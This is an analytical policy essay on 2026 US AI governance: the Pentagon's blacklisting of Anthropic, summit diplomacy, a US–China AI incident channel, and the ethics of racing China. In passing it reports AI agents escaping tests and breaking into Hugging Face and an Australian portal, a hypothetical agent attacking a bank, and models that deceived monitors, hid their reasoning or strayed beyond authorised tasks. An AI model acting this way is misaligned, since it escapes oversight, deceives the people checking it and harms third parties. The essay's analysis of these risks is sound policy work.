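The Pentagon's central argument is that democratic institutions should decide how the military uses AI. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws, and commanders answer to both, whereas nobody elected Amodei. If each supplier could add its own limits, the military would fight under a collection of private rules that could change with a company's management. Existing law already restricts surveillance and the use of force. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain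 Risk* reports that the Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for the two barred purposes. The Pentagon therefore saw the dispute as being about who decides which uses are allowed.

The Pentagon's practical argument is that a unit under missile attack cannot wait while lawyers discuss whether a defensive task counts as autonomous warfare. Michael said Anthropic had suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to request an exception. The D.C. Circuit's majority also warned of the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

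These are strong reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else. Amodei accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. But these are much weaker reasons for a designation that could damage Anthropic's business with customers outside the Pentagon.

### The case for letting suppliers refuse

Anthropic's supporters reply that "lawful" use covers a great deal. American agencies have bought location records and other personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and the courts have not clearly settled whether they may. Analysts could never read all of this data, but an AI system could combine it into a profile of almost anyone. Hegseth can also rewrite the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons. Until Congress passes clearer limits, a supplier's contract may be one of the few outside checks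 on these uses.

Limits set by AI companies are a poor substitute for law because the Pentagon can avoid them by choosing a less cautious supplier. Hegseth told Amodei that many other vendors had never raised concerns like Anthropic's.

The argument about reliability is stronger, and the government's case supports it. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas worried at the hearing that the model was "still unpredictable" and that Rao called it "a fundamental black box". If Claude is too unpredictable for the Pentagon to trust in its computer systems, it is also too unpredictable to choose whom to kill. The same concern applies to other companies' models.

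The designation could also discourage other companies from warning about their products. In Lin's case, 38 people who work on AI at major companies argued that it would chill professional debate about dangerous uses. CCIA, a technology trade association, calls the September ruling troubling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and says it adds to contractors' uncertainty. Employees of OpenAI and Google still publicly supported Anthropic in court, but they did so in a personal capacity, and a company with large government contracts has more to lose.

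The Pentagon responded differently to an earlier refusal. In 2018 Google decided not to renew its work on Project Maven after employees protested. The Pentagon found other suppliers and later gave Google more business.

### How China and Europe treat their suppliers

Chinese companies have much less freedom to refuse. A 2017 law requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and another law lets the state requisition civilian resources for defence. Under its military-civil fusion policy, the government also encourages private companies to develop technology that the armed forces can use. The military gets much of this technology through ordinary purchases. Georgetown University researchers who studied Chinese military contract notices from 2023 and 2024 found that many AI suppliers were private companies or universities outside the traditional defence industry. The military can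 also download open-weight models such as DeepSeek's without asking the developer.

Some Chinese companies have objected in principle to military use of their technology. The robot maker Unitree signed a 2022 pledge against arming general-purpose robots. Two years later, Chinese soldiers displayed rifle-carrying robot dogs that looked like Unitree's, and the company said it had not sold them to the military. No Chinese AI developer is publicly known to have refused a military contract and challenged the government in court. Anthropic did both and won one of its two cases. The ability to do this is a real advantage of the American system. Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act, which would have brought American practice closer to China's, but he did not carry out the threat.

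European governments have mostly worried about depending on foreign suppliers. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced an agreement with Mistral to run the company's models on infrastructure that France controls. This arrangement addresses the fear that a supplier could switch a model off in wartime, but it does not stop a model from refusing a task. Germany buys attack drones from Helsing, a Munich company that says it sells only to democracies. The full contracts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether European suppliers have negotiated limits like Anthropic's. No European government is publicly known to have labelled a domestic AI company a security risk for seeking such limits.

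European governments can also exclude suppliers on security grounds. Britain's Procurement Act 2023 lets ministers put a company that threatens national security on a debarment list, but they must normally notify the company first, and it can go to court before the listing takes effect. The American law of 2018 also normally requires notice and a chance to respond first. Hegseth used its exception for urgent threats after months of negotiation, and he allowed the military to keep using Claude for up to six months.

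## Summits, United Nations votes and talks with China

Foreign governments that object to American AI policy have to rely on diplomacy. The United States led much of the early diplomacy on AI safety under Biden. Under Trump, it has turned against many international efforts to govern AI, but it has stayed in a network of national testing bodies and opened talks with China about AI risks.

### Diplomacy under Biden

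In 2023 the G7 countries began talks on generative AI, called the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct. Under the code, developers of advanced systems should test for biological threats, invest in cybersecurity and respect intellectual property. The code also covers models that could copy themselves. Kraus reports that Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI, said the code was "built heavily upon" the promises companies had made to the White House. The United States had given its allies a shared list of dangers to test for, but the code relied on companies' goodwill, as the American promises did.

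In March 2024 the United States introduced the UN General Assembly's first major resolution on AI. All 193 member states, including China, supported it. It covered only civilian AI and was not legally binding, which made agreement easier.

The Biden administration went further that September, when it was among the first governments to sign the Council of Europe's convention on AI. The Council is a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, and countries outside Europe can join the convention. Unlike the UN resolution, the convention is a treaty and binds the states that ratify it. The Senate must consent before the United States can ratify it.

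Kraus notes that the United States sought exemptions for private companies. The final text applies the convention's principles to governments' own use of AI but lets each state choose how to deal with risks from private companies, so the United States could probably ratify the convention without passing a law on frontier models.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the same month the Biden administration launched the US AI Safety Institute. South Korea hosted the next summit in Seoul in May 2024, and companies there promised to publish safety frameworks. Kraus describes both meetings as "safety-minded".

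France shifted the emphasis to economic opportunity when it hosted the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. The meeting ended with AI investments worth at least $100 billion. The United States and Britain refused to sign its closing statement, which discussed AI ethics.

Vice President JD Vance explained the administration's thinking in a speech at the summit. He dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and said countries would succeed in AI by building it, according to the German Marshall Fund. He argued that restrictions could paralyse a very promising technology, criticised European laws on privacy and online platforms, and warned against "ideological bias" in AI. He still wanted international rules, but ones that would help the industry grow.

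The complaint about ideology has some basis. Kraus acknowledges that people sometimes use "AI safety" to cover misinformation, diversity and climate change, and that all three appear in the G7's code of conduct. But cyberattacks and engineered diseases are not partisan subjects, and Trump's own AI Action Plan treats such dangers as national security matters. A government that objected only to the disputed topics could have proposed a shorter text about those dangers.

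The Action Plan instead criticised international efforts in general. It said that "too many" of them had "advocated for burdensome regulations" or for vague codes of conduct that promote "cultural agendas". The G7, which includes the United States, had already moved in the administration's direction. Its June 2025 statement on AI dealt mainly with prosperity, and the main risks it mentioned were strain on power grids and some people missing out on the technology's benefits.

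By the New Delhi summit in February 2026, American officials were using the meetings mainly to promote American products. *Allies and partners* (Scott and Pan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, presented the details of an American AI Export Program at the summit. The program would combine leading AI companies from other countries with American technology and offer new financing, partly through the World Bank. A new corps within the Peace Corps, the American volunteer agency, would help buyers use AI in public services. The United States also made an agreement with India that favours "pro-innovation regulation".

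Exports can help safety if the products are secure and the seller helps customers use them well. In work published on 1 June 2026, Scott and Pan recommend that the United States and its partners write common safety standards for exported AI. They also found that allies doubted American intentions, and that some Europeans feared Washington could use a "kill switch" to force concessions. Eleven days after publication, the Commerce Department's letter led Anthropic to cut off all its customers from two models, which made that fear much easier to believe.

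The administration has also pressured other governments over their binding rules. Kraus reports that it lobbied against implementing the EU's AI Act. In February 2025, Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital taxes and similar measures hurt American companies. Because the United States has no federal frontier AI law, weakening the European one could reduce binding oversight of American models overall, though some foreign rules may be unfair to American companies.

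### Testing bodies and scientific reports

In autumn 2024 the United States announced an international network of AI safety institutes, which is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The German Marshall Fund reports that the Trump administration has kept the United States in the network, alongside eight other countries and the EU.

The network is developing the science of testing. This is useful because two laboratories can reach different results about the same model if they ask it different questions or give it different tools. When CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute reached similar conclusions about GLM-5.2's cyber abilities, each finding made the other more credible. Countries that can't afford large laboratories also benefit if they can trust results from elsewhere.

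The change of name followed a change in American priorities. In March 2025 NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of its partner scientists, and told them to prioritize reducing ideological bias. Scientists can measure whether a model helps people make a weapon without calling the work "safety", so the new vocabulary need not stop useful tests. Dropping fairness matters more, because bias in areas such as hiring needs its own tests.

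Scott and Pan call the network an "excellent starting point" for sharing information about AI risks. They want the United States and Britain to share their test results with other countries, eventually in real time. American policy has moved toward sharing less. The White House has reportedly restricted what CAISI publishes, and its own testing framework may stop developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The network will be much less useful to other countries if the United States shares its methods but not its results.

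Other projects gather evidence instead of testing models. Kraus mentions the British-backed International AI Safety Report and the UN's efforts in 2025 to create an independent scientific panel on AI. The German Marshall Fund suggests that Europeans and Americans could work together in the safety report's writing group. It advises Europeans to speak of catastrophic risk, cybersecurity or children's safety, because such proposals are more likely to succeed in Washington than proposals about "AI safety".

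### The road to an agreement with China

American and Chinese officials held their governments' first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. Biden and Xi reached their agreement on nuclear weapons six months later.

Trump and Xi agreed to resume the dialogue when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to Caixin Global. CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying the United States could hold such talks because it was "in the lead". Chinese commentators instead attributed the talks to Washington's fear that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai in July, according to Asia Times (2026).

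Each explanation makes the side offering it look good. Bessent's also raises doubts about how long the talks will last, because a government that talks only when it is ahead may stop if its lead shrinks. Yet the risk of a misunderstanding would probably be greater if the two countries were level and each feared falling behind.

Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York the weekend before Xi's September visit to Washington. Sedensky's *Bessent* (2026) reports that the Americans proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. The two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries'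 trade consultations.

Linking AI to trade makes the AI talks less likely to lapse, because trade officials meet often and have the attention of both presidents. But either government could suspend the talks over tariffs, and neither the US Treasury nor the Chinese commerce ministry specialises in testing models.

### The September agreement and the alert channel

At the end of Xi's visit, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the arrangement the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both announcements, and the Chinese one still calls it a dialogue on AI. The difference in name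 matters little. Both texts are only a few sentences long and leave the details open.

In the weeks before the visit, neither government had seemed eager to restrain AI. Trump had called fears that AI threatens humanity a "sick conspiracy" to help China. Chinese state media had accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of spreading fear to help the United States. Amodei had argued that stricter regulation of frontier AI would need cooperation between the two countries. A channel for AI incidents let both presidents respond to concern about AI safety without limiting their own companies.

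Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes during a test and breaks into a Chinese bank. Chinese investigators trace the attack to American servers and suspect the National Security Agency. American officials could use the channel to explain quickly that the agent is out of control and how the bank can block it. Without that explanation, Chinese officials might retaliate as if the US government had ordered the attack.

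Washington can send the message only if it knows about the escape. OpenAI missed its own agent's escape in July, and no federal law requires frontier developers in general to report such events. Requiring developers to report incidents to a federal agency would therefore make the channel with China more useful.

Officials must also decide which incidents count. Berkowitz found no clear answer and no explanation of what each side would have to tell the other. EconoTimes reports in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that officials have not said publicly who will staff the channel or what will happen after an alert. The channel also covers only the United States and China, so it would not have helped Australia in June 2026, when, according to ChinaTechNews, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal.

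Some journalists have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. A hotline works only if someone answers it, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The new channel will need officials who are allowed to respond during a political crisis, when the two governments are most likely to misread an AI incident.

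### The meeting in Shenzhen

Bessent set out wider aims on 10 November, when he said he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could be more valuable than the alert channel, because good tests can find faults before something goes wrong, while a warning comes afterwards. American officials would have to choose carefully what to share, since a method for checking whether a model's safeguards work is fairly safe to disclose but a detailed list of successful cyberattacks is not.

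Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This agreement is broader than the 2024 one on nuclear weapons but just as vague.

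It is not clear whether officials held a separate round of the AI dialogue in November, as the September announcement promised. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over chips continued. The administration had released its rule on rented chips three days before the meeting, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expected the new restrictions to test the improved relationship. The presidents still met, which suggests that both governments can discuss AI risks while competing over hardware. They expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could settle what counts as an incident.

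### How Britain, the EU and China behaved

Britain also refused to sign the Paris summit statement. Soon afterwards it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech, although it had promised in 2023 to study bias and misinformation. But Britain also increased its spending on testing, signed a cooperation agreement with Canada's institute and held its first AI dialogue with China. A government can therefore reject a summit statement and still do serious work on safety, and Britain has been more willing than the United States to pay for that work.

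Before France hosted the Paris summit, it had tried to weaken European law. In 2022 it proposed extending the AI Act to general-purpose models, but by late 2023 it opposed binding rules for them. Kraus links the change to Mistral, a French developer founded in 2023. One of its co-founders, the former minister Cédric O, warned that the costs of the AI Act could "kill Mistral". In 2025 Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in applying the act, and the EU later postponed its rules for high-risk systems. European governments loosened or delayed rules at home while they hosted and joined international discussions about responsible AI, though the EU kept its binding duties for frontier developers.

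China presents itself as a supporter of international rules. Its vice president, Han Zheng, told the UN in September 2026 that countries should take a "people-centered approach" to AI. Scott and Pan report that China has contributed to the UN's Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, and offers developing countries open AI technology. These efforts can spread the benefits of AI, but they also win customers and allies for China. Beijing gives up little by supporting general principles, because its own registration rules do not cover open-weight models that Chinese developers release abroad.

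### Empty texts and an absent leader

Defenders of American policy can say that summit declarations do little. They are voluntary, and the countries that favour them have often weakened their own rules. The United States has kept up technical work with allies and is talking to China, the only other country with a comparable AI industry. The German Marshall Fund argues that Europeans exaggerate the American retreat, because the federal government still has rules for its own high-risk uses of AI and CAISI still studies threats to national security.

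This is a fair defence of the decision not to sign in Paris, which probably had little direct effect on safety. But it doesn't explain the wider policy. The administration did not object to the Paris text for being too weak, and it has accepted vague texts elsewhere, including the G7 statement on prosperity and its own agreement with China. It has also opposed substantive European rules. A simpler explanation is that it avoids forums that could lead to limits on American companies and prefers those where it can promote exports or deal with Beijing directly.

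Critics reply that a forum on frontier AI loses much of its purpose if the country with the leading developers stays out. Other governments can agree on a testing standard, but Washington has more power to make an American company follow it before training or releasing a model. Kraus warns that leaders who do not prepare together may end up "scrambling to act under intense time pressure" without the necessary trust or institutions. Scott and Pan expect rivals to fill the gap left by the United States with their own standards.

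The critics are right that American absence does harm, but a new declaration would not remove that harm. American participation mattered most when it contributed something practical, such as a model for the G7's code or a network of laboratories. Scott and Pan point to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which 59 states signed in 1968 under American leadership. The Soviet Union helped to write that treaty during the Cold War, so rivalry with China does not by itself rule out a binding agreement on AI. It would be easier to start with a narrow agreement in which governments tell one another about escaped models and share the results of tests for biological and cyber dangers. The United States already discusses both subjects with other governments, and it would not have to accept the parts of the Paris agenda that it rejected.

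## Whether leading the AI race can itself be responsible

The most general defence of American conduct is that the United States makes the world safer by keeping the most powerful AI out of worse hands. Many officials and company leaders hold this view. If they are right, a strong lead matters more than a federal safety law, and a law that caused the country to lose its lead could do harm.

### The case for staying ahead

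The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Someone will build very powerful AI, whatever the United States does.
2. China, the likeliest alternative leader, would use it worse or build it less carefully.
3. A country with a lead can afford to slow down and make its systems safe, while a country in a close race cannot.
4. The United States therefore acts responsibly by staying ahead.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) contains one of the fullest versions of the argument that leading can be responsible. The company wants democracies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, mainly by tightening chip controls and stopping Chinese developers from copying American models. It warns that in a neck-and-neck race companies would feel pressure to skip prudent testing and governments would hesitate to regulate. Chhabra (2025), a former Biden official who now works for Anthropic, told senators that access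 to chips was the most important controllable factor in whether China could close the gap. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States could give up part of a healthy lead to get safety right.

Some academic theory supports the premise that a leader can be more cautious. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams that compete to build powerful AI and can go faster by skimping on safety. In the model, a team that knows it is far enough ahead takes full precautions, because it will win anyway.

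Trump's argument for leading is simpler. On 13 September 2026 he told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" and that winning would help address the risks, according to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026). He did not propose using any of the lead to develop AI more cautiously.

### Whether someone else would build it anyway

Someone will probably build very powerful AI eventually, since several companies in two countries are trying. But the timing matters, and the United States influences it heavily because most frontier developers are American.

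An American slowdown might also slow China. Anthropic says that Chinese developers have stayed close partly by copying American models. If so, every better American model gives them something better to copy. Amodei (2026) admits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that being ahead "also accelerates the field", although he thinks that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable.

The argument also assumes that a careful developer can keep powerful AI under control. Amodei believes this and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts the point without arguing for it. If nobody can control powerful AI, it matters much less which country builds it.

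### Whether China would be worse

The claim about China combines two worries, one about how its government would use AI and one about how carefully its companies build it. The evidence for the first is strong. Chinese security agencies have used facial recognition and mass collection of personal data to repress people in Xinjiang, and Anthropic expects better AI to make such repression cheaper and less dependent on human enforcers.

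*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that authoritarian rule is internal to a country and does not make it a threat to others. This is true in general, but Anthropic also accuses China of hacking foreign governments and companies and selling surveillance technology to other autocrats. The United States spies abroad too, and the Pentagon insisted on a contract without Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans. The most important difference is that Americans can challenge their government in court and vote it out.

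Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025, and none had published tests for biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear risks. It also cites a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic competes with these companies, but CAISI later also found weaknesses in the safeguards of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model.

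Chinese policy documents show more concern about safety than these results might suggest. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 government and company documents from the two countries, marking each passage that discussed a risk or a way of governing AI and then judging how far the countries agreed. It found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy, and strong overlap on the need to tell users how AI systems work. In September 2025, Chinese standards officials also published a second AI Safety Governance Framework, which discusses loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction but is not binding.

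The comparison has limits. Siddiqui and colleagues collected the documents in April 2024, before Trump revoked one of the main American texts, Biden's 2023 executive order. About two-thirds of the documents were Chinese. The documents also record what officials and companies say rather than what they do. Chinese companies therefore look less careful than American ones in their published testing, but China's national policy does not look clearly less careful than that of the United States.

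### How much time a lead can buy

A simple calculation shows how much caution a lead allows. Suppose the leader is *g* months ahead and cuts its speed to a fraction *r* of its rival's, while the rival continues as before. The gap shrinks by 1 − *r* months every month, so the rival catches up after:

*g* ÷ (1 − *r*) months

However much a leader slows down for safety work, it gains only as much extra time as the length of its lead. If it is six months ahead and slows to half speed, its rival catches up after 12 months. The leader makes six months' worth of progress in that time, so it has gained six months for safety work. If it stopped completely, its rival would catch up after six months, and it would again have gained six months.

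CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute estimate that the best Chinese open-weight models are roughly four to seven months behind American ones in cyber abilities. By that estimate, the United States could gain about that much time by slowing down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The lead Anthropic wants would be long enough for that, but the present one probably isn't. The United States could gain more time if Chinese developers depend on copying American models, because they would then slow down too.

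Amodei's case for using the time now is stronger than the case for a pause in 2023. He argues that earlier models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control, whereas current ones show these problems clearly. He also fears that within six to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet.

### What companies and the president did with the lead

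OpenAI gave the clearest example of caution in 2026. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

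OpenAI gave up a product launch because of the decision, but it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The company was willing to delay a model by weeks, much less than the year or two that Amodei wants.

On 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources on debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some models had hidden their reasoning or written false explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models.

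The sources are anonymous, and nobody knows what share of employees agrees with them. But both companies took the concern seriously in their replies. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The July break-ins support Anthropic's point, because the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face had not been released.

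Companies also continue to use models they do not sell, and Amodei says that AI is increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. Holding back a release may therefore protect the public from misuse without slowing development much.

Trump treated America's lead as a reason not to slow down. On 26 September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and compared warnings about AI to "hoaxes" such as climate change, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He also opposed combining American and Chinese efforts because a leader does not "open it up". Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, defended Trump's instincts. But under Trump's position the country would never become cautious, because falling behind would give it even more reason to hurry.

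The national lead also gives individual companies little room to slow down, because they still have American rivals close behind. Only a rule or agreement that covers all of them could turn the country's lead into time for safety work.

### When a leader gains by slowing down

The table uses invented scores to compare a leading country's choices. The country scores 10 points if it keeps the lead and 2 if it loses it. A disaster subtracts 40 points, and slowing down subtracts 1 because it delays benefits. The risk of disaster is 20% if the leader races, 10% if it slows alone but stays in front, and 5% if both countries slow. In the last row, these risks are a tenth as large.

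| Situation | Leader races | Leader slows | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival races and the lead is short | 2 | −7 | Race |
| Rival races and the lead is long | 2 | 5 | Slow |
| Rival slows too | 2 | 7 | Slow |
| Rival races, the lead is long and AI is much safer | 9.2 | 8.6 | Race |

For example, if a leader with a long lead slows down alone, it gets 10 points for its position, loses 4 for the remaining risk (10% of 40) and 1 for the delay, and ends with 5.

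A country with a short lead should do what its rival does, whether that is racing or slowing down. With these scores, it should slow down only if it is at least 64% sure that the rival will too. Inspections and shared test results can raise that confidence enough to make a slowdown rational, even between countries that distrust each other.

The last row resembles Trump's view. Someone who thinks the danger is tiny has little reason to slow down even with a long lead, so Trump's dispute with Amodei is largely about the size of the risk. A company's scores would differ from a country's, because a company would suffer only a small part of the harm from a disaster.

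### Whether talk of a race creates one

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned that describing AI development as a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make cooperation harder. Their warning is consistent with the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which hostility between teams can make a disaster more likely. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. He also asks how a small lead in models becomes military dominance when factories, energy and alliances matter too.

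In 2017, five years before the American chip controls, China set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, so American rhetoric alone did not create the competition. But each side's progress alarms the other. After Mythos was announced, a Chinese security analyst quoted by Anthropic said that China was "still sharpening our swords" while its opponent had acquired a Gatling gun. Anthropic presents the remark as proof of the American lead, but it is also evidence that such a lead can push a rival to hurry.

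Trump has repeatedly cited China when rejecting limits on AI. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he and his allies dismiss the safety concerns as overblown or self-serving. Anthropic had warned that fear of falling behind could make governments reluctant to regulate, and by September 2026 the American government was reluctant even though the United States was ahead.

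### The request for an antitrust waiver

On 12 September Amodei proposed a slowdown in three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democracies would coordinate on safety standards and speed, and governments would then seek an agreement with China and other authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second raised a legal problem because section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

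Sam Altman of OpenAI answered that the work did not have to wait for an exemption or a law. OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On 18 September, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they seek an injunction and triple damages, and want to represent other subscribers. The plaintiffs allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would require, so customers get less for their money. Their evidence is public statements and press reports. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer, the other leaders' replies as acceptance, and the request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew the risk.

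The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself and that companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption, and they do not claim the safety concerns are fake. To win, they will have to prove an actual agreement, and showing that the companies publicly supported the same idea may not be enough. If they do prove one, the companies' good intentions might not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the society's argument that price competition would endanger the public.

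Politicians and regulators gave the antitrust waiver a mixed reception. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported an attempt to create one through Congress. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reported that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, speaking for himself, said companies asking for both regulation and an exemption wanted to protect themselves from new competitors. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration later took a similar view. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a "ruse" but still proposes a way to structure safety talks.

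The suspicion is reasonable, because a few dominant companies could use talks about the pace of development to divide the market or keep prices high. But they can probably do a lot of safety work together without an antitrust exemption. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for cooperation than the debate suggests. For example, companies can ask the Justice Department to review a proposed joint project and say in advance whether it would challenge the project. Sharing a method for detecting deceptive models carries much less legal risk than agreeing on a release date.

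Trump's accord of 29 September made the administration's position less consistent. Under it, rival companies meet regularly to set standards, but a presidential pledge cannot change the Sherman Act, which restricts agreements between competitors. Congress could avoid most of this antitrust problem by setting the limits itself, since a company that slows down to comply with a law has not made a private deal with its competitors.

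### Credit and blame for what companies do

American companies publish much of the world's AI safety research, and competitors abroad can use it. The US government does not automatically deserve credit for this. Under the UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility (2001), a private company's conduct counts as the state's own if the state directs or controls it, or acknowledges and adopts it. No federal law required most of this research. The government can claim some indirect credit for funding universities and for maintaining a legal system that lets companies publish bad news about their own products.

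The government is not directly to blame for every failure. OpenAI's staff, for example, ran the tests from which the company's models escaped. But a state can also fall short on due diligence by failing to prevent harm, and Congress had set no rules for such tests.

The companies' requests for regulation make this failure harder to excuse. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei described political institutions as far too slow for AI, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted the government to have the power to stop dangerous models. In his November essay, he asked for a law requiring risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside companies, along with limits on how fast AI may improve itself and on the overall pace of development. Altman said he would welcome federal safety requirements, and OpenAI's chief scientist proposed industry-wide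 limits. Trump asked why companies would want regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy".

One reason for caution about these requests is that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei called for a slower one, as Karpf points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Karpf also opposes letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic's leaked bill shows that a company can ask for regulation and still want it to be mild. But a government that distrusts the companies' proposals can write stricter ones.

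The administration is fully responsible for its own interventions. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) describes a "shadow AI policy" of decisions about particular companies, made with few published standards. Officials forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, so they cannot consistently claim that AI safety should be left entirely to the market.

### What people abroad and Americans want

*How People Around the World View AI* reports a Pew Research Center survey of more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries, conducted in the first half of 2025. In the median country, 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. This gives some support to the claim that the world would rather have America than China in charge, but most people in the typical country did not express trust in either. The survey came before the Fable shutdown, so trust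 in the United States may have changed since.

Americans appear to want more caution than their president does. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that promotes American leadership in technology, surveyed 3,128 adults in April and May 2025. Of these, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop it as fast as possible even with fewer rules. An AP-NORC poll published in October 2026 found that most American adults thought AI was developing too fast.

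These polls undermine any claim that the public demands speed at the expense of safety. But they do not show how much of the lead Americans would give up for safety. Gallup's question did not mention China, and some people who favour safety rules might change their minds if they expected China to overtake the United States.
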